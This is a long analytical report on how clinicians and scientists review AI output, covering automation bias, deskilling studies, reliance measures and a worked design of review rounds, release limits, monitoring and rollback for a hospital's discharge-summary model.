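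Feedback may also have two opposite effects at once. In the first email experiment, people who named useful words for the weaker model trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate. Looking closely at its errors may have lowered their opinion of its accuracy, while being able to influence it may have made them more willing to rely on it. If so, the overall effect on trust would depend on which influence was stronger in a given task. A developer who measured only trust would miss that users had noticed more errors.

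A direct test would give everyone the same drafts. Some participants would correct facts and others would correct style, with about the same amount of work, and each group would have a comparison group that only read the drafts. If correcting facts lowered trust by as much as in the 2020 experiment and correcting style had no effect, the test would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Recruiting that many people is feasible with online workers but very hard with physicians.

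### Trust over years of real updates

None of these experiments put the participants at much risk. An online worker loses almost nothing if an AI system misses a face. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) argues that the lack of risk is a serious weakness, since trust involves having something to lose. Only one study in the review used a task that was risky in itself, taking apart large batteries for recycling.

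The experiments were also short. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session, so it can't show whether an effect lasts. People's dislike of a system they have just spent ten minutes correcting may fade by the next day or grow over a year.

Experts who use a system for years can learn things about it that they couldn't learn in a short experiment. The radiologists in Thailand said they had learned which findings their system often got wrong, and checked those more carefully. This is a good way to calibrate trust, but it works only until retraining changes which findings the system gets wrong.

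The closest evidence on trust during real updates comes from freight transport. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr and colleagues, 2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They had come to trust the system over time despite its flaws, but inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve it disrupted this process by making the system harder to understand and control. Updates that use feedback can therefore reduce trust, even when they are meant to build it.

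The experts also sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat every override as a sign of distrust or a correction to learn from. The study relied on the experts' own accounts and did not compare people who gave feedback with people who did not.

We found no study that follows clinicians' or scientists' trust through real rounds of retraining. Penda Health's clinical officers rated their AI tool higher after the company acted on their comments. But Penda never retrained the model, and everyone had the improved tool, whether or not they had commented on it.

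Studies of systems that really learn often can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better system, as Honeycutt and colleagues note. They avoided this problem by deceiving participants with a system that never changed. A hospital could separate the two effects without deception, because its physicians usually share one model. It could randomly choose half of them to send corrections to the developers, while the rest edited their drafts as usual without contributing to training. Everyone would then receive the same retrained version, so the new version could not explain a difference in trust between the two groups.

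After each round, the hospital could also tell some physicians in each half which of the lines they accepted were wrong. Judging by the puzzle experiment by Jones and colleagues, this might calibrate their trust better than asking them for corrections.

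## Can experts still catch the model's errors after many rounds?

If feedback rounds work, the model's errors become rarer, which makes them harder to catch. Suppose a physician reviews 20 drafts a day and notices 30% of the wrong ones. When 10% of the drafts are wrong, she finds about three errors a week. When 2% are wrong, she finds one about every eight working days. Because she has little reason to expect an error in any given draft, she will probably read less closely and notice even fewer.

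*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip checks most often under heavy mental load. On this account, a busy physician who skims reliable drafts is saving her attention for tasks that go wrong more often.

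*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a mammography experiment in which readers received a run of correct AI suggestions and then some wrong ones. Their accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was right to between 20% and 45% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions can therefore strongly sway readers, but researchers would need a second group that saw errors from the start to measure how much the earlier correct suggestions contributed.

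### When review makes a good model worse

Suppose an expert reviews 100 proposals, of which 90 are right. She wrongly rejects 2 of the 90 and catches 3 of the 10 errors. If she fixes the 3 errors but replaces the 2 correct proposals she rejected with wrong ones, 90 − 2 + 3 = 91 proposals end up right, so her review raises accuracy from 90% to 91%.

Now suppose that further feedback raises the model's accuracy to 98%, while the expert's rates stay the same. She wrongly rejects about 2.2 of the 98 correct proposals and catches 0.6 of the 2 errors, which leaves 96.4 right. Her review has nearly doubled the number of errors. In general:

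accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of correct proposals that the expert rejects (2/90), and c is the share of errors that she catches (3/10). At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 93% of the time. If the model were right 98% of the time, her wrong rejections would lower accuracy to 97.8% even if she caught both errors in every 100 proposals.

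The assumption about rejected correct proposals is pessimistic, because a physician who doubts a correct diagnosis may only order another test, which then confirms it. But even if half of her wrong rejections ended that way, accuracy would still fall, to 97.5%. The calculation also counts all errors equally, though an expert who catches nearly every fatal error is worth having even if she misses most small ones and lowers average accuracy.

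In this example, an expert who approved every proposal without reading it would score 98%, higher than the expert who reads them. Final accuracy therefore can't show whether anyone is checking the proposals.

### Two rates that measure reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues that can show whether experts still catch the model's errors. The expert answers first, then sees the model's proposal and may change her answer. Both rates count only the cases in which the expert's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, or the reverse.

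Suppose that the expert in the example had answered all 100 cases herself before seeing the original model's proposals:

| | Her first answer was right | Her first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal right (90) | 70 cases: she accepts all of them | 20 cases: she accepts 18 and rejects 2 |
| Proposal wrong (10) | 5 cases: she rejects 3 and accepts 2 | 5 cases: she accepts all of them |

Relative AI reliance is the share of the expert's own errors that she corrects when the model is right, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her own correct answers that she keeps when the model is wrong, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always accepts the model's answer scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

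The rates also separate two reasons for missing an error. The expert accepted seven of the ten wrong proposals. For five of them, she didn't know the answer either, so reading more carefully might not have helped. For the other two, she knew the right answer but relied too much on the model and accepted its answer instead.

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw the answers and citations of CORA, a system that searches medical literature before responding. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

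The physicians clearly didn't accept everything CORA proposed. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the cases, so the physicians would have scored five points higher by always accepting its proposals.

### Trials with deliberately faulty advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this with physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% did. The group given suggestions containing serious errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group given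 error-free suggestions.

The course evidently didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group that worked alone, so it can't separate how much error-free advice may have raised one group's scores from how much faulty advice may have lowered the other's. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), gives clearer evidence of harm. Systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of those recommendations did not remove the effect.

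In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples to judge whether it was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their judgement to agree with it 67 times. These changes introduced more errors (38) than they corrected (29).

The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate may understate the problem, because most of the 560 assessments probably included no wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. This fits poorly with the idea that people under pressure simply check less often, although there are too few cases to rule it out.

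In routine screening, experts working with AI have done well. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. This is much stronger evidence about patients than any experiment with written cases. However, no group had AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists' checking added.

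### Do experts lose the skill they need for checking?

Automation bias affects how an expert judges a proposal. Years of AI help could also make her worse at the task itself, and she would then miss errors even when she checked carefully.

The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

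Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. She also suspects that the two groups of patients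 differed in ways the analysis couldn't correct.

Detection was also low in the later period with the AI switched on, at 25.3%, which was below the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take the low rates without AI as a sign of lost skill, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But heavier workloads or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

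Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
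|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found neither group measurably better or worse after AI than before, though it could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may fall while endoscopists are using AI on other days, as in Poland, and recover once they stop using it.

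*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against that explanation. A Japanese centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and detection did not decline in the rooms without it, but three years of practice could have hidden a loss. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that invasive cancer was found more than twice as often in the group without AI. Its authors suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. They argue that the difference is too large to be chance, but the study matched patients rather than randomising them, so one group may have had more cancers to find.

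These studies do not prove that experienced endoscopists suffer a lasting loss of skill. People who learn a task with AI may be at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what a reviewer has to do.

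Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether such losses matter. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he notes that doctors have harmlessly lost skills that the stethoscope made unnecessary. Patients may well benefit while the AI is on. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI raised detection at every skill level in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, replies that AI needs human supervision for as long as doctors use it, because its performance can change when conditions around it change. If Ahmad is right, hospitals can let doctors lose a skill only if they have another way to notice when the AI gets worse.

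### What is approval worth when the model is better?

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents work through a case as a panel of doctors might. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system was correct in 80.3% and the physicians in 46.8%.

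Suppose a physician and a model with the first pair of scores make unrelated errors. The model would be right and the physician wrong in 53% of cases, and the reverse would happen in only 6%. If she overruled the model whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to her own 36%. Her agreement would be good evidence if she had reached the same diagnosis before seeing the model's, because two independent judges seldom make the same mistake, but it would be much weaker evidence if she had read the model's answer first.

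An older trial suggests that physicians already reject good advice from a stronger model. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. AI Consilium describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI were not shown to do better than AI alone.

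Microsoft's comparison measured whether physicians could find a diagnosis, so it doesn't settle how good they are at reviewing one. Recognising that a proposed diagnosis is wrong can be easier than finding the right one. A physician might never think of a rare disease but, if a model proposed it, know at once that it doesn't explain the patient's rash.

The comparison also left out much of ordinary practice. MAI-DxO questioned another AI agent that looked up answers in existing records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026). It never dealt with a patient who forgets a symptom, misunderstands a question or looks much sicker than the notes suggest. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and neither took part.

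In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, physicians scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 21 physicians had no access to textbooks or help from colleagues. That objection is now weaker, because the physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials and the gap remained wide, though they still couldn't consult colleagues.

A newer model can also perform worse than an older one. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, while the later GPT-5.5 scored 72% without Microsoft's system and almost 87% with it, according to Inc. Russia. A reviewer who had started checking less carefully because of GPT-5's record could easily have missed the drop to 72%.

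### Context, values and accountability

A common reply is that even if a model diagnoses better, experts still supply context, values and accountability. These need separate tests.

In principle, clinicians can catch some of the model's errors because they often know things that its inputs don't contain, as the phoned-in potassium result showed. Trials that use written test cases can't show the benefit of this extra knowledge, because they give everyone the same facts. Sánchez calls the claim that clinicians integrate context better a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The Penda trial is discouraging, since the clinical officers had the patient in front of them and reviewers still considered most of their responses to red alerts unjustified. However, the reviewers may have missed some of what the officers knew.

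If the expert contributes context, she should add missing facts before the model answers. Asking her to approve the answer afterwards works poorly, because she may not realise which fact was missing.

Patients' values are harder to measure than diagnostic accuracy. Whether an 85-year-old should risk surgery or live with the symptoms depends on what that patient values, which a physician can misjudge too. None of the trials above measured whether physicians' review brought treatment closer to what patients wanted.

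When an expert is accountable for a decision, the patient knows who must answer for it, which is worth having whether or not it prevents errors. But accountability doesn't make the expert better at finding errors. In the example with the 98% model, she approves 1.4 of the model's errors per hundred proposals and adds 2.2 of her own. Fear of blame for the errors she approves might lead her to reject more correct proposals.

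A fair test would involve real patients and compare a model alone, a model given the clinician's extra facts, and a model whose answers a clinician could overrule. Microsoft's planned work at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is a step towards this. According to UA.News, consenting patients will interact with the system while receiving standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The researchers will also need to know what happened to the patients to determine which was right when the two differ.

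### Showing uncertainty and evidence

A display could show reviewers where to look when they can't read everything closely. Researchers tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't see these signals.

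This is the most direct evidence for any remedy here, but the study planted errors in half of the cases, and the light is more useful when errors are that common. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of correct ones. If half of the proposals are wrong, 89% of red lights mark a real error. If only 2% are wrong, that share falls to 14%, and physicians may soon learn to ignore the light.

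Citations and explanations can mislead. In the CORA study, physicians judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. When most of them found a supporting citation, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who thought a citation supported it kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the true effect could be smaller.

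*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers from a model often limited or lowered physicians' accuracy, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help. The information displayed with a proposal therefore needs to correlate with whether the proposal is right, and developers can check this against ground truth before anyone uses the display.

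### Judging first

There is only weak evidence that experts protect their own judgement by committing to an answer before they see the model's. The physicians in the CORA study answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong. The pathology experts also judged first, and most of their switches were harmful. Both groups might have done even worse if they had seen the advice at once, but neither study tested this. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found that AI improved on conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second, which gives no reason to think that judging first is essential.

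Asking experts to answer before they see the model's output also takes time. A physician who writes her own discharge summary before reading the model's draft loses the time the draft was meant to save. A hospital could instead ask for a first answer on a small random sample of cases, which would be enough to calculate both reliance rates and would give developers labels that the model hasn't influenced.

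### Inserting known errors

A hospital can also plant known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of the trial in Pakistan, uses planted errors this way. None of the trials described here tested whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. It might, because reviewers would see errors more often and could learn immediately which ones they had missed.

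The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If she catches 30 of 100, it runs from about 21% to 40%. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a tenfold overdose may still miss a blood thinner that was wrongly stopped. The software must remove every planted error before the text can reach a patient's record.

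Experts can keep reviewing proposals even if they catch few of the model's errors, but the effect of a rejection should change. Suppose the expert reviewing the 98% model can no longer overrule it alone, and each of her rejections goes to a second expert, who settles 90% of them correctly. The first expert still catches only 30% of the errors and still rejects 2.2 correct proposals per hundred, but accuracy after review is now 98.3%, slightly above the model's 98%.

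## How can expert review become a standing process rather than a one-off check?

Second opinions, planted errors and independent first answers all take experts' time, which is already short. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*), and the scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google employees helped lead the study, but Google has little reason to exaggerate a problem that its products may be making worse.

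More time for review would solve only part of this problem. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) distinguish the shortage of time from a "cognitive gap" between the effort it takes to check an AI contribution and the expertise and attention a researcher has.

Scientists already check AI output selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers without telling ChatGPT.

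In a standing process, the organisation decides before each round of review how many proposals experts will judge, how to choose them and what results would keep a new version out of use.

### One round at an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital's model drafts 1,000 discharge summaries a month, and the hospital runs a feedback round every three months. Four physicians review drafts, and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. Version 7 of the model is in use, and the developers want to replace it with version 8.

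| Step | What happens | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the reviewers | Five physicians practise on the same drafts for two hours each | 10 |
| 2. Measure version 7 | Two physicians independently judge each of 300 random drafts, at 10 minutes per review | 100 |
| 3. Settle disagreements | The senior physician decides 30 drafts, at 10 minutes each | 5 |
| 4. Collect cases for learning | One physician corrects each of 300 drafts chosen for training, at 10 minutes each | 50 |
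| 5. Test before release | Physicians judge drafts by version 7 and two candidates on 300 reference cases, at 5 minutes per draft | 75 |
| 6. Release and monitor | The new version starts on some wards, and the next round's random sample begins | Part of the next round |
| 7. Report back | The developers tell the physicians what their feedback changed | A few minutes each |

The total is 240 hours, or 4.8 minutes for each of the 3,000 drafts in the round. The tool therefore has to save physicians that much time per summary to offset the reviewers' time.

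At a hospital group producing 30,000 drafts per round, the same review would average less than half a minute per draft, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly depends on how many drafts the model writes. Small hospitals using the same model could therefore save a lot of time by sharing the review, but each would still need to check some of its own cases. HACHI's brain injury model, for example, did much worse at one hospital than at another in the same organisation.

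### Who reviews, and how they prepare

Reviewers should do the same kind of work as the people who use the drafts, but they shouldn't judge drafts for their own patients. They also need shared rules. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a report from ByteDance's medical AI team on a model that reads medical images and text, describes a senior panel that wrote guidelines for the licensed physicians who labelled images. The guidelines covered body regions, lesion types, diseases and treatments. The panel then reviewed and corrected all the labels, and the report gives precision and recall above 95% after this audit. If the panel's judgement was also the standard for those figures, they show only that the labels followed the panel's rules.

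At our hospital, each physician first spends an hour judging the same six drafts alone. In the second hour, the group compares answers and writes down a rule wherever they differed. The most important rule defines a serious error, such as one that could lead the next doctor to give a harmful treatment or omit a necessary one.

Discussion may not bring experts as close together as one would hope. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them judged each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, about the same as chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time on judgements where researchers said they were strongly confident.

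Discussion alone did not improve agreement overall, which was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure rests on about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Discussion did reveal that some researchers had misread a proposal. Our hospital therefore keeps each reviewer's first answer as well as the revised one, and records how confident she was.

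People who can do this work may become harder to find. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes how two biologists used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that drives many cancers. They spent nearly an hour correcting the system before it read any papers, because it had mistaken the protein clusters they wanted to target for the drug. Without that correction, the 108 strategies it proposed would have been aimed at the wrong problem.

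They noticed the mistake because they knew the biology. Students usually gain this knowledge through the routine work that AI is now taking over. A hospital could have trainees judge some of the randomly chosen drafts as extra reviewers and compare their answers with the final decisions. The answers wouldn't count until the trainees were good enough.

### A random sample for measuring

Each of the 3,000 drafts must have the same chance of entering the random sample, and reviewers judge the model's original text, not the version a physician has already edited. Suppose they find no serious errors in 300 drafts. The true rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

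(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free drafts. Reviewing each draft twice would take 1,000 hours.

| Serious errors found in 300 random drafts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
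|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

A good overall result can hide a problem in a small group. If 30 of the 300 patients had stopped taking a blood thinner, and the reviewers found no serious errors in their summaries, the upper bound on that group's serious error rate would still be 9.5%. A hospital concerned about blood thinners needs to sample more of those patients.

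In our example, reviewers find six serious errors in version 7's drafts. They then check the signed summaries and find that the discharging physicians had corrected four of the six. So the model made a serious error in 2% of its drafts, but only 0.7% of the signed summaries that reached the next doctor contained one. Comparing the two rates shows how well physicians catch errors before signing, although six errors are too few for a reliable catch rate.

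### Why chosen cases can't give the error rate

The developers select the 300 drafts for training differently. They use active learning to pick drafts that are likely to be wrong or uncertain, because the model can learn more from them. This makes the error rate among these drafts almost useless as an estimate of the error rate across all drafts.

Suppose 60 of the 3,000 drafts contain a serious error, a rate of 2%, and 42 of those 60 are among the 300 drafts the method selects. A manager who calculated the error rate from the selected drafts would get 14%, seven times the true rate.

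The trend in the error rate among chosen drafts can also be misleading. Suppose that in the next round the number of serious errors falls to 30, or 1%. The hospital has time to correct only 150 chosen drafts, and 24 of them contain a serious error. The rate among chosen drafts has risen from 14% to 16%, although the model makes half as many serious errors.

Reviewers can use the chosen drafts to estimate the overall error rate if they also check a random sample of the rest. For example, they might check 300 of the 2,700 drafts that the method did not choose and find two serious errors. Each sampled draft represents nine, so the estimate is 42 + (2 × 9) = 60 serious errors, which is correct. Without the second sample, reviewers cannot estimate the overall error rate, because nobody has checked any of the other drafts.

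### Two reviews and one record

Two reviewers judge each randomly selected draft without seeing each other's answers. This doubles the number of reviews but makes it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers miss. Suppose the first reviewer found five serious errors and the second found four, including three of the first reviewer's five. The second reviewer therefore caught 60% of the errors the first one found. If she caught the same share of all serious errors, there were about 6.7 in total (4 ÷ 0.6). Together the reviewers found six, so they probably missed about one.

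This calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer catches are no easier for the other to catch. But both may miss a subtle error, so the true number of errors is probably higher.

Once the hospital has a reasonable estimate of the catch rate, having two physicians review every draft is wasteful. The same 100 hours would cover 500 drafts if two physicians reviewed each of 100 drafts and one physician reviewed each of the other 400.

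Where the reviewers disagree, the senior physician reads both reasons and decides. For each judgement, the record includes:

- the notes the model received, the original draft and the exact model version, including its instructions and stored rules
- whether the draft came from the random sample or was chosen for training
- each reviewer's verdict, reason and confidence, and whether she had seen another model's answer first
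- whether the notes support the correction
- the final decision and who made it

A useful entry might read: "Serious error. The draft omits that the team stopped the blood thinner on day three, which is recorded in the progress note." Just marking the draft "wrong" would be faster, but developers couldn't tell from that whether to retrain the model, add an instruction or fix a missing data connection. Recording where the notes support a correction also lets developers keep unsupported edits out of the training data.

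### Limits that version 8 must meet

Before training starts, the hospital sets the limits that a new version must meet on the held-out reference set. If it set them after seeing the results, it would be tempted to choose limits that the new version passed.

The set contains 300 cases. For each one, physicians have already listed three facts that the summary must include, as in Stanford's MedFactEval, so a review takes only five minutes. The hospital deliberately included 60 patients who stopped taking a blood thinner. This makes the set unsuitable for estimating the error rate on the wards, but better for comparing versions on a known weakness. Physicians judge the drafts without knowing which version produced them.

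| Result on the reference set | Most allowed | Version 7 | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error (of 300) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Required facts missing (of 900) | 90 | 90 | 50 | 54 |
| Drafts with a laboratory value not in the notes (of 300) | 3 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Stopped blood thinners missing (of 60) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first candidate was trained on edits that the notes could not support, and it learned to invent laboratory values. It did better than version 7 on every other measure, so a single average score might have hidden the problem. The developers removed those edits and retrained, and the second candidate passed. Reviewers spent 25 hours on the failed candidate.

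A limit on rare errors separates good versions from bad ones only roughly. A candidate with a true serious error rate of 4%, twice version 7's, would exceed the limit of six about 95% of the time. But a candidate with the same rate as version 7 would also exceed it about 39% of the time, by chance. A stricter limit would reject more good versions. A limit of zero, for example, would reject a version with a true rate of 0.2% in 45% of tests.

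The fall in serious errors from six to three could easily be due to chance, so the hospital can't claim on this evidence that version 8 is safer. The result for required facts is more convincing. Suppose the second candidate included 60 facts that version 7 had missed, and missed 24 that version 7 had included. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split.

A reference set also becomes less reliable as a developer tests more candidates on it. If a developer tests 20 candidates that all have version 7's true error rate of 2%, there is a 71% chance that at least one will make two or fewer serious errors. That candidate would look much better than version 7 but be no better on new patients.

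To prevent this, the hospital limits the number of tests and replaces part of the test set each round. It adds 100 cases from the latest random sample and retires the 100 oldest, which can then be used for training. The other 200 random cases can also be used for training once the hospital has recorded version 7's error rate. All of one patient's hospital stays must be kept together, either in the test set or in the training data, or the model could be tested on a patient it was trained on. The 200 cases that stay in the test set let the hospital compare results with earlier rounds, while the new ones cover new drugs and changes in how staff write notes.

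### Monitoring and rollback

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that version 8 will work on the wards, so the hospital first releases it on a third of them, where it writes about 77 drafts a week. Physicians on the other wards continue to use version 7. The hospital may also need a regulator's permission.

Suppose version 8 makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts. If the reviewers check 23 of its drafts a week and restore version 7 when they find three serious errors in one week, they have only a 41% chance of restoring it each week. After three weeks, there would still be a one-in-five chance that the faulty version was in use.

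They can do better by moving some of the quarter's checks to the days after the release. If they check 75 drafts in the first week and restore version 7 once they find six serious errors, the chance of catching the problem that week rises to about 77%. At the normal error rate of 2%, this rule would almost never cause a false alarm.

Automatic checks are faster still. Software can compare every laboratory value in a model's draft with the patient's record the same day the draft is written. It can also flag late data, which Kopanitsa linked to declining performance.

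The hospital should also track physicians' edits by type. If physicians suddenly start deleting laboratory values, the new version is probably inventing them. The total amount of editing is harder to interpret. If physicians edited 60% of version 7's drafts but only 40% of version 8's, the drafts may have improved, or the physicians may have stopped reading them closely. The random sample can distinguish these explanations because it shows how many errors were in the drafts and how many remained after sign-off.

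Rollback means restoring the whole previous system. If version 8 came with new instructions and stored rules, restoring only version 7's weights would create a combination nobody has tested. The hospital should practise the switch before each release and name someone who can order it at night without calling a committee.

Restoring version 7 doesn't correct the summaries that version 8 has already written. In two weeks on a third of the wards, the faulty version would have produced about 154 drafts, including about 15 with serious errors. If physicians catch two-thirds of such errors at sign-off, about five summaries with serious errors would be in patients' records. Because the hospital logs which version wrote each draft, it can find all 154 summaries and recheck them in about 26 hours.

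### Telling experts what their feedback changed

The developers send a short report to everyone whose edits or reviews they used. In it, they might write that version 8 omitted one stopped blood thinner in 60 test cases, compared with four for version 7. They should also include what they didn't use. For example, they might have left out the phoned-in laboratory results because the model had no access to them, and connected the model to the laboratory system instead.

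The report should warn physicians about anything the new version does worse. A physician who has learned to check version 7's medication lists closely may need to pay more attention to version 8's follow-up appointments. The hospital can also privately show her the serious errors she signed off on, which may help her judge how much to trust the system.

### Sending experts the cases on which models disagree

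A hospital or developer can save time by using other models to select the cases that need an expert. In *MedXIAOHE*, a ByteDance team gives the same image and question to several independent models and measures how much their answers agree. If the models disagree substantially, or their answers leave an important finding or conclusion unclear, medically trained annotators check the answers against the facts and rank them to produce preference pairs for training.

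In another part of the process, a medical model answers each question several times, and the team compares the answers with labels that physicians have checked. If none of the answers match the label, the team samples more answers or sends the question to a physician. This may reveal that the question is hard or that the label is wrong.

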